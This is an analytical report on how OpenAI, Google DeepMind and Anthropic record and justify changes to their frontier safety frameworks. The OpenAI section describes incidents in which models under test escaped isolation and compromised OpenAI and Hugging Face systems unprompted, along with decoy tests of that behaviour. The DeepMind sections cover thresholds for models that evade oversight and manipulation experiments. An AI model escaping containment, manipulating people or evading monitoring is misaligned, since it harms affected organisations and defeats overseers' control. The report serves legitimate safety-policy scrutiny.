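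Such differences are to be expected because an announcement is partly publicity. An announcement also covers a single day, whereas a log that carries over from version to version lets readers follow one rule through several years. Anthropic's log does this, with gaps, for its AI research threshold. OpenAI's appendix is called a log but covers only this revision. It has no entry for the beta, and it opens with "Key changes include", so it may omit some changes. It will become a running log only if OpenAI keeps these entries in the next version and adds to them.

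OpenAI promised in the framework to review it at least once a year, but did not promise to publish the outcome. Because there is only a single date, an outsider can't tell from either record whether the company held a review in the following year and found nothing to change.

OpenAI disclosed at least one change more openly in the post than in the appendix. The change allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. The appendix mentions this in the second half of an item that begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", while the post gives it a separate bullet that includes the conditions.

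### The stated changes

The table sorts the appendix's twelve items by the same rules as before. "None or checkable" marks the three changes for which OpenAI credits another company's framework, since coders could reasonably disagree about whether such a credit is evidence.

| Item | Stated change | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relationship between capabilities, risks and safeguards spelled out | Clarity | None |
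| 2 | High and Critical defined by the kind of risk they create | Clarity | None |
| 2 | "Low" and "medium" levels dropped | Experience | Unnamed |
| 3 | Five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track | Clarity | None or checkable |
| 4 | AI self-improvement tracked as a separate category | Threat model | None |
| 4 | Nuclear and radiological risks moved to the research tier | Threat model | None |
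| 4 | Persuasion removed from the framework | Threat model | None |
| 5 | Research Categories created | Threat model | None |
| 5 | Other autonomy risks moved to the research tier | Threat model | None |
| 6 | More detail on drawing out a model's full abilities | Clarity | None |
| 6 | Automated tests, with "deep dives" to check them | Convenience | Unnamed |
| 7 | Safeguard guidelines for each risk | Threat model | Unnamed |
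| 8 | Capabilities Reports | Convenience | None or checkable |
| 8 | Safeguards Reports | Convenience | None or checkable |
| 9 | Each safeguard assessed separately | Clarity | None |
| 10 | Safety drills given less priority | Convenience | None |
| 11 | Risk judged against that from other companies' models | Clarity | None |
| 11 | Safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a dangerous model | Threat model | None |
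| 12 | Roles in decisions spelled out | Clarity | None |

OpenAI gave clarity as the reason for seven changes, arguments about threats for seven, convenience for four and experience for one. It gave a reason for every change, though several amount to little more than the word "clarify". Anthropic gave no reason for nine of the changes in its log.

On a strict reading, three of the 19 changes have unnamed evidence and 16 have none. OpenAI's post credits testing, outside experts and lessons from the field for the update as a whole. A generous coder would apply that credit to every change and count 16 with unnamed evidence and three with checkable evidence. The strict reading is better because a general credit doesn't show which changes the testing supported.

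OpenAI does mention testing in connection with the new safeguard guidelines. It argued in the introduction that its evaluations had shown even its most advanced models, without safeguards, to be too weak to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. The evaluations support only the first claim, while the reason for the change is the second, a forecast that readers in April 2025 had no way to judge. The forecast proved right. OpenAI was approaching its High threshold for biology by June 2025, released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and rated Astra Critical that September.

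OpenAI's explanation for dropping "low" and "medium" is easier to check, and it is only partly accurate. The company wrote that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". But "medium" was the limit for release under the beta, since OpenAI could deploy only models that scored at or below it once their safeguards were in place. OpenAI may have meant that nothing happened when a model moved from low to medium, which fits the beta's text. The lower levels also let outsiders see how a model's abilities were growing before it became dangerous.

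The ninth item is labeled "Clarify" but changes the substance, so it gets a flag. Under the beta, testers ran dangerous-capability tests on the model with and without safeguards, and the score with safeguards decided whether OpenAI could release it. OpenAI now assesses how well each safeguard works instead, but it didn't explain what was wrong with the old method. One likely problem is that a model can score low by refusing to answer, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to someone skilled at getting around refusals. If OpenAI had seen this happen, citing an example would have made this unsupported change one of the best supported in the list.

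### Credit to other companies

The three changes that might count as having checkable evidence rely on two footnotes for it. In one, OpenAI wrote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework had partly informed its five criteria. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available in 2021) and either immediate or irreversible. In the other, OpenAI noted that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP, and linked to the document.

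That link provides little support for the change. Anthropic had introduced its own reports six months earlier without citing evidence that they would help. The fact that two companies adopted the same practice shows that both found it reasonable, but not that it works. The footnotes are still useful because they show where the ideas came from.

The Capabilities Reports were also less new than the appendix suggests. OpenAI wrote there that it had "established" them, but described them in the post as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'".

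Before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards in response to a rival, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protections, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI doesn't commit to a comparable standard of evidence for ordinary revisions of the framework.

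OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The table lists this argument under threat models because it concerns where the danger comes from. A company that simply wanted to keep up with its rivals would make the same argument, so the promised evidence matters.

### How outsiders read the revision

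The removal of persuasion drew the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) put it in the headline, reporting that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's post mentioned the removal only in a sub-point.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation for excluding persuasion in the box inside the framework. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and listed its other measures against them, such as banning the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigating influence operations. It concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The several documents linked in the same paragraph cover OpenAI's other work on persuasion and don't show that the risk is too small for the framework.

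In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that some aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the beta's Critical level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. This comparison is a serious objection. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, but a chatbot's opinion of its developer's policy is weak evidence.

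In the beta, OpenAI called persuasion at the Critical level a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The new version defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A tool that could control a state could surely cause that much harm. OpenAI may have concluded that such a model was implausible or that the ability couldn't be measured reliably, but it didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. The beta had committed OpenAI to evaluating persuasion in its models, so it should have had results to cite.

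Because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, the framework's records also leave out later changes to its rules on the subject. OpenAI now handles persuasion partly through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which it updated on 29 October 2026.

Fortune also reported, accurately, that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the beta already let OpenAI release a model with High abilities if safeguards brought its score down to medium. Under the new version, OpenAI can release such a model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The main difference is that a judgement by the company's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, has replaced the score the beta required.

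The Decoder's coverage of the revision also cited reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI said it used automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, and testing had to keep up. OpenAI's post did not mention that the length of its reviews was already in dispute.

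### The Hugging Face incident

By August 2026, OpenAI had much more specific evidence to draw on. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

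Axios mentioned one unreleased model, but Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High for cybersecurity, was also involved in the breach. Fortune also reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model and that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

OpenAI explained in its post of 18 August that it had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave a blunter explanation, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

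In response to the incident, OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its models had been running during the breach. It added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. The company also tested its older safeguards retrospectively and believes that those on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the incident is mainly evidence for stricter rules on internal testing, and is less relevant to the rules for release.

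### The evidence about Astra

Astra was not involved in the breach, so the evidence about its abilities is a separate reason for revision. OpenAI first disclosed this evidence on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The post did not identify the evaluations or the experts.

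The September post was more specific. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version. While taking it, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

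That meets the definition of checkable evidence, because OpenAI names the benchmark and reports the result. Outsiders can't verify all of it, since the second benchmark is internal and the results reflect a level of access most users don't get. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, so others could eventually confirm those flaws.

OpenAI judged these results against the threshold it wrote in April 2025, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The beta had required them across all software projects.

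### From changed practice to a changed framework

The August post is a detailed record of changes to how OpenAI works, but it did not include any revised framework text. The table compares the main changes with the framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's practice since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | For models rated High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
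| Isolation | Isolated workloads and network controls for all High models | Stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code, and more barriers between risky work and the internet |
| Critical models | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards | The strictest security for work on Astra, with a pause on work that falls short |

Monitoring is the clearest candidate for a change tied to an incident. OpenAI disclosed what went wrong, which activities it had left unmonitored and what it now requires. It also said that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. If OpenAI adds this requirement to its framework and attributes it to the breach, that will be the first stated change from either OpenAI or Anthropic made mainly because of an incident.

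Isolation would be harder to classify because the framework already required it for High models. A log entry that presented it as new would hide the more useful lesson, that the existing controls had failed or that OpenAI hadn't fully applied them.

OpenAI also stressed to reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios. Both explanations can be true, but a change log that cited only "more capable models" would be much less informative than the August post.

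It is unclear how large the revision will be. Axios reported that OpenAI was "rewriting" the framework, while OpenAI wrote in its post that it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. Readers could easily compare an amended text with the 2025 version, but after a complete rewrite they would depend much more on OpenAI's summary, as they did on Anthropic's summary for version 3.0 of its RSP.

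### The missing successor

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had published no new version when it rated Astra Critical 16 months later. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had paused.

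The framework still sets out detailed safeguards only for High models, so readers can't learn from it what OpenAI requires for a Critical one. OpenAI may believe that its September post, which describes Astra's safeguards at length, specified that standard.

The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version, and none seems to have followed by early December. OpenAI's total therefore remains 19 stated changes.

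Some of the promised rules may end up outside the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether it meant the next Preparedness Framework or another document. If it chooses another document, the Preparedness Framework's change log could omit the rules that the Hugging Face incident did most to bring about.

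## Google DeepMind's version notes

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) three times. It explained versions 2.0 and 3.0 in blog posts, and for version 3.1 it put a list of six changes in the framework itself. Anyone who saves the framework now saves the list too, but the company gave far fewer reasons there than in its posts. Google DeepMind states 17 changes across the posts, the list and the footnotes of version 2.0. For two of them, it clearly relies on a study that a reader can look up.

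### From blog posts to a list

Version 2.0, from February 2025, ends with a short section called "Updates and changes". The section links to version 1.0 and logs one correction, to an incorrect web link that Google DeepMind fixed on 21 March 2025. To learn how version 2.0 differed from 1.0, readers had to look in the framework's footnotes and the announcement post, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

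In version 3.0, Google DeepMind renamed the section "Past Updates and Changes" but included only links to the two earlier versions. The company added the six bullets in version 3.1, in April 2026. They cover only that version, so readers still can't use the list to follow a threshold from 2024 to 2026. The list will become a running log if the company keeps adding to it.

Google DeepMind did not issue a separate press release for version 3.1, but added two short paragraphs to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues. There the company explains that the new Tracked Capability Levels should help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", a purpose the bullets don't mention. Few readers would look for this explanation in a post that announced an earlier version.

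### The stated changes

| Version | Stated change | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | RAND's security levels replace the company's own | Research | Checkable |
| 2.0 | A recommended security level for each capability threshold | Threat model | None or checkable |
| 2.0 | One procedure for safeguards at every misuse threshold | Convenience | None |
| 2.0 | An approach to models that deliberately undermine human control | Threat model | None |
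| 2.0 | Autonomy removed as a risk domain | Threat model | Unnamed |
| 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Research | Checkable |
| 3.0 | Misalignment protocols added to the AI research thresholds | Threat model | None |
| 3.0 | Safety reviews extended to large internal deployments | Threat model | None |
| 3.0 | Threshold definitions "sharpened" | Clarity | None |
| 3.0 | More detail on risk assessment | None given | None |
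| 3.1 | Tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Threat model | None |
| 3.1 | Misalignment merged with AI research risk | None given | None |
| 3.1 | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Threat model | None |
| 3.1 | Higher security for misuse thresholds | Threat model | None |
| 3.1 | More detail on risk management | None given | None |
| 3.1 | Description of internal governance | None given | None |
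| 3.1 | Glossary | None given | None |

Google DeepMind justified eight changes by citing a threat, two by citing research, one by convenience and one by clarity. It gave no reason for the other five. The six bullets count as seven changes because merging the two risk domains did not require creating a tracked level for stealth. The count excludes the repaired link, which corrected version 2.0 and was not part of a revision.

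A coder could interpret "more detail" as a wish for clarity, which is how a similar item in OpenAI's log was coded. That would move two changes out of "none given" without altering their evidence. The "sharpened" definitions are flagged because the new wording could change which models cross a threshold.

On a strict reading, two changes have checkable evidence, one has unnamed evidence and 14 have none. A more generous reading would also count the general credits in the two posts. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government, and had used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. In September, Flynn and colleagues credited similar collaborations, "lessons learned" and evolving best practices. With these credits included, three changes have checkable evidence, seven have unnamed evidence and seven, all from version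 3.1, have none.

Google DeepMind named 47 people who developed, led or contributed to version 2.0, and in the framework it also thanked seven outside bodies: Apollo Research, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. That is more than OpenAI disclosed about its outside experts. But Google DeepMind did not say what any of these bodies advised, so a reader can't connect them to particular changes. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no acknowledgements.

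### Reasons in the footnotes

Google DeepMind explained two of the 2025 changes in footnotes that readers of the post could easily miss. One change concerns safeguards for publicly released models. Version 1.0 described four levels of safeguards, numbered 0 to 3. Level 2 required a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with testers confirming that the safeguards worked. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous capability, which the company called an open research problem.

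Version 2.0 replaced the levels with a single process derived from Level 2. In the post, the company called this "more rigorous" and said that all critical capabilities deserved it. The process is more rigorous than Level 1, but for models that would have needed Level 3, it replaced a requirement that nobody knew how to meet with a process that the company could follow. The company wrote in the footnote that the process "extends naturally" to those cases, but did not explain why. Version 1.0 had not assigned levels to particular capabilities, so outsiders can't tell which models the change affected.

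The other footnote records the removal of the Autonomy domain, whose only threshold concerned autonomous replication. Google DeepMind said that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that for misuse "our threat models suggest" no heightened deployment safeguards were necessary. It didn't publish those threat models. Anthropic had demoted autonomous replication four months before Google DeepMind, and OpenAI did so two months after. All three companies downgraded much the same danger without pointing to an analysis that others could examine.

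### What RAND's report supports

In the February 2025 post, Google DeepMind said it had "drawn on wider research" to update its security levels. The research can be identified from the framework, which cites RAND's report on protecting model weights, with page numbers. Version 1.0 had its own scale from 0 to 4 and listed rough equivalents from an interim RAND paper for most levels. Version 2.0 replaced that scale with RAND's five levels.

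That deserves full credit as checkable evidence, because a reader can look up what a security level is supposed to achieve. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

Google DeepMind, not the report, decided which level each capability needs, and it gave a short rationale for each threshold. For example, it recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, because the poorly resourced people who would gain most from such a model were unlikely to be able to steal it. It recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something far more dangerous. These arguments are reasonable, but they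 are the company's own, and it took only goals and principles from RAND, not the report's concrete measures. A reader can therefore look up the goal but can't tell whether the company meets it.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation for its misuse thresholds from level 2 to its own "Security Level 2+" but left the rationales almost word for word as they were, which made them harder to follow. For the cyber threshold, the company still argues that higher security is "likely not warranted", because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. In September 2025, it used the same argument to explain why level 2 was enough.

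The bullet names non-state actors and insiders as the people the company wants to stop. But Google DeepMind lists background checks both among the possible extra measures at level 2+ and among the "baseline controls" it already relies on against misuse by insiders, so it may have written down some security it already had. The company could have explained in a sentence whether it saw a new threat or was updating the text to match its practice.

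### The research behind the manipulation threshold

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Flynn and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research, and linked to a paper. No other change in the three revisions is linked so directly to a study in its announcement.

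*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is a conceptual paper that separates rational persuasion, which works through facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide. It maps the harms that could follow, from economic to political, and the psychological mechanisms involved. It also gives reasons to think that AI changes the danger, since a chatbot can adjust its approach as the user replies and work in small steps over a long conversation, and humans can review only a fraction of what it writes.

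This supports Google DeepMind's decision to treat manipulation as a risk. The company's claim to have built on the research is also credible, because El-Sayed, Sasha Brown and Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the paper, had contributed to the first version of the framework. But the paper offers little help in deciding where to set the threshold. It argues that existing safeguards concentrate on harmful outcomes and neglect the harm in the process of manipulation, whereas Google DeepMind then defined its threshold by outcomes, namely changed beliefs and severe harm.

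The paper doesn't explain the timing either, since it came out in April 2024, a month before version 1.0, and the company waited two more versions to use it. Regulation may have played a part. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, also covers harmful manipulation and defines it mainly by outcomes, though Google DeepMind did not mention the Code in its post. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two companies moved in opposite directions on a closely related risk in the same year.

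Experimental evidence came later. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reported nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies worked as follows:

1. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100.
2. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Others read information cards that favoured one side.
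3. In one version of the chat, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive.
4. Participants rated their view again, and chose whether to act on it, including with money.

The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's post about the research, reports that the model's success varied by subject and country and that it was least effective on health. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. The variation by subject fits the threshold's emphasis on particular high-stakes contexts, because a model that seems harmless in one subject could still be persuasive in another.

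The study has two limits as evidence for the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind, so their measure of success mixes manipulation with honest persuasion. They also tested only minor harms, since causing serious harm to participants would be unethical. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 three weeks after the study, with the same definition of the threshold and the same warning that research on severe manipulation was "nascent". The warning was still fair, but the company could have added a line to the version notes saying that it had considered the results and left the threshold unchanged.

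### A level for less severe harm

The new Tracked Capability Levels are below the Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind set out different requirements for each.

| | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Alert threshold set in advance | Yes | No |
| Assessment of the risk left after safeguards | Yes, with a safety case | Yes |
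| Recommended security level | Yes | No |

A model reaches the critical level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm "at severe scale", and the tracked level if that help creates a "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, GovAI's reviewer welcomed the earlier warning but complained that the company never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The difference could be between ten deaths and a thousand, or between a thousand and a million.

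The phrase "material risk" leaves more room for judgement. A model that slightly raised the chance of a mid-sized attack might not reach the tracked level, depending on what the company counts as material.

In its updated post, Google DeepMind said the levels were meant to catch lesser risks sooner, but it did not explain why it needed them in April 2026. A test may have shown that a current model could already help with a smaller attack, which governments and customers would want to know. Or the company may have been filling a gap. In version 3.0 it had sharpened its critical levels to pick out the threats that deserved "the most rigorous governance", and lesser threats then had no formal level. In that case, the levels would not reflect a new finding about any model. The bullets fit both explanations.

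### Why misalignment joined AI research

Misalignment in this framework is the risk that a model works against the people who are supposed to control it. Google DeepMind added a separate section on it in version 2.0, with two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model at the lower level can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. In version 3.0, the company called this section "illustrative only" and set no rules for when this risk would be acceptable.

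In version 3.1, Google DeepMind moved misalignment into the same domain as AI research. The lower of the earlier misalignment levels became the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, with an almost identical definition, while the higher one has no counterpart in the new version. Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including in risky uses inside Google, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk is too high.

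The company gave no reason for the merger in its notes. GovAI's reviewer wrote that it was "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models and require similar mitigations", a guess that earlier and later texts support. Flynn and colleagues had argued in a September 2025 Google DeepMind post that a model able to speed up AI research would probably be used in AI development, where a misaligned model could do more damage. In version 3.1, the company also applies the same safeguards procedure to both risks. Google DeepMind could have explained this in one sentence and linked to the post.

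An explicit reason would also have given critics something to test. The framework defines tracked levels as concerning significant but not severe harm. The company therefore treats a model that might significantly undermine human control as less than a severe risk until it can also greatly accelerate or automate AI research. That could be right if research is the main way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but not if a model with little research ability could do severe damage in, say, a power grid or a bank. The reviewer called this level "arguably the most important TCL to get right" and found its definition vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it.

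### Review inputs and reported inputs

Version 3.0 was the first to list the sources that Google DeepMind promises to draw on "as necessary" in its reviews, and version 3.1 keeps the same list. The explanations of the two versions mention few of these sources.

| Source named in the framework | Explanation of version 3.0 | Explanation of version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of adherence to the framework | Unspecified lessons from earlier versions | Not mentioned |
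| High-quality research | One linked paper | Not mentioned |
| Information shared through industry forums | Unspecified collaborations and best practices | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Version 3.1 was the first revision after the company made this promise. It came less than seven months after version 3.0, before the yearly review was due. Google DeepMind can revise the framework whenever it likes, so the early revision doesn't prove that anything went wrong. But readers can't tell from the notes whether the company had completed a review or, if so, what prompted it.

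The absence of evaluation results is the most surprising, because Google DeepMind had published some. *Our approach to safety* refers readers to the company's safety reports for full results, and the report on Gemini 3 Pro includes the manipulation tests that Akbulut and colleagues later expanded. If those or any other results in the report influenced version 3.1, Google DeepMind could have let readers check the change by including a link in the bullet.

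## Changes the records leave out, and when changes were made

A change record that gives no reason still shows readers that something changed, but if a company never mentions a change, readers can find it only by comparing two versions of the framework.

### How to compare two versions

Anyone can compare two versions with ordinary software, but the raw result needs some work:

1. Save both versions and extract the plain text, without page headers and contents lists.
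2. Remove harmless differences. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the FSF, Google DeepMind switched from British to American spelling and changed many mentions of "CCLs" to "T/CCLs" to include its new tracked levels. Software marks every one of these edits.
3. Match passages by subject, not by section number. Google DeepMind moved misalignment from section 4 of the FSF to section 3, so software may show the old text as deleted and the new text as an unrelated addition.
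4. Decide whether each remaining difference changes what the company must do. Zhu's test for a material change works well here.
5. Look for the difference in every change record, including web pages and later reports.

A redline saves the reader most of the first three steps. Anthropic has published redlines only for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 of the RSP, so readers have none for 2.0 and 3.0, the versions that made the largest changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published any.

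### Unlisted changes in Google DeepMind's version 3.1

A comparison of Google DeepMind's version 3.0 with version 3.1 turns up at least seven changes that the company's six bullets don't identify.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly promise | Framework "updated" at least once a year | Framework "reviewed" at least once a year | A little |
| Instrumental reasoning | Two levels | One level | Yes |
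| Stopping unsafe deployments | "reliably prevent" | "prevent" | Hardly |
| New versions of a model | Further assessment if abilities rise materially | Further assessment only if the rise could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | Yes |
| Early warnings far from a critical level | Company may add more assessments | Company may change the warning threshold | Yes |
| Internal uses that need review | Large-scale | High-risk | Yes, but it could make the rule stricter or looser |
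| Conditions for accepting a risk | Given as examples | Given as the conditions | Yes, it makes the rule stricter |

Google DeepMind's new promise to review the text yearly would let it leave the text unchanged for years, and outsiders might see nothing in that time. Still, requiring changes to a policy that doesn't need any makes little sense, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a yearly revision. The company also wasn't about to miss a deadline, since it published version 3.1 five months before its first yearly update was due.

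The missing level of instrumental reasoning is more serious. It described a model that could undermine human control even while the company monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind had no safeguard to offer for such a model, so removing the level withdrew no protection, but it did remove the point at which monitoring would stop being enough. The remaining tracked level gives monitoring of a model's reasoning as its example of an added safeguard, and no later level marks where that safeguard is expected to fail. In its list, the company wrote that it had "incorporated" the misalignment domain into a combined one, which suggests that nothing was dropped.

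Version 3.0 used the word "reliably" twice, both times to describe what Google DeepMind believed its process could achieve, so removing it didn't reduce what the company promised. The shorter wording may be more accurate, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives any developer a reason to avoid overconfidence.

The new condition for reassessing a model probably has the largest practical effect. Under version 3.0, a material increase in a model's performance was enough to require a further risk assessment. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company therefore has to judge the danger before running the assessment designed to measure it. It may use lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to do this, but it doesn't commit to using them. A plausible reason for the change is that a developer that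 updates its models often would otherwise have to repeat a long assessment for many harmless improvements.

The company sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give early warning. When a model reached an alert threshold but was still far from the critical level, version 3.0 suggested additional assessments. Version 3.1 instead suggests that the company might update the threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, but raising it would also let the next model get closer to the critical level before triggering an alert.

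The change to internal uses could make the framework stronger or weaker. A small project in which a model automates AI research now needs a safety review, while a large but harmless deployment doesn't. That seems better aimed at the danger, though the company decides which uses count as high-risk. Google DeepMind had listed reviews of large internal deployments as an improvement when it announced version 3.0, so it should have disclosed that it replaced them seven months later.

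The last row shows that companies also fail to mention changes that make their rules stricter. In version 3.0, the company would accept a risk "if, for example" certain conditions held. It has since removed "for example", although the conditions still leave it plenty of room for judgement.

Google DeepMind's bullet about including "more detail on our risk management process" would lead readers to expect a longer explanation of the old rules, not new ones. Google DeepMind could argue that the bullet covers several of these edits, since readers can use it to work out roughly where to look.

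### OpenAI and fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly objected that the April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune reported. None of the 19 changes that OpenAI stated concerns fine-tuned models, so Adler was right that the company had not mentioned this one.

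Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. It can teach a model more about a subject or stop it from refusing requests. Ordinary tests could therefore underestimate what a determined attacker might get out of a model, and tests of a fine-tuned version can show this. The omission matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone steals its weights, and less if people can use the model only through OpenAI's own products, where the company controls the training.

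OpenAI may have had a practical reason for dropping the requirement. Preparing a special version of each model for each danger takes time, and the company was moving towards faster, automated tests. It could have said so in the appendix, where it promises in one item to give more detail on how it draws out a model's full abilities. A reader of that item would expect more thorough testing and have no reason to suspect that OpenAI had removed a requirement.

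Adler nevertheless welcomed the update overall. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, tentatively welcomed it too. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he called the new structure more sensible and said the framework dealt much better than before with misaligned models in internal use. But he complained that OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so he didn't consider the framework much of a commitment.

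### What outsiders found in Anthropic's version 2.0

Six months earlier, Stein-Perlman had made the same kind of comparison for Anthropic's first major revision, setting old and new passages side by side in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Anthropic had promised in the first RSP that "any updates will be noted" in the document, but Stein-Perlman and several commenters found changes that it hadn't described in its log.

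The most important omission is the wider exception that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival is reckless. The first RSP allowed this only in consultation with governments, and it required Anthropic to make its case publicly as far as possible. In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the consultation requirement and promised instead to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. It put the new terms in a footnote. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but wanted Anthropic to be much more explicit about the danger it would be adding, for example by estimating how many people its systems could be expected to kill each year. The omission matters because the exception applied to all the required safeguards.

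Anthropic also replaced "containment" with "security". Containment had covered both theft by people and the danger that a model might copy itself out of the company's control. Stein-Perlman noted that the old ASL-3 rules did little about this second danger, so the change made little difference at the time. It would have mattered more for the higher safety levels, where a model might be able to escape.

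In a smaller omission, Anthropic announced the longer interval between evaluations, but not that it would only "routinely" check whether six months had passed. Stein-Perlman noted that if the company checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it would miss the six-month mark. He thought Anthropic surely intended to keep to six months and objected mainly that the vague wording made its commitment harder to compare with other companies' commitments.

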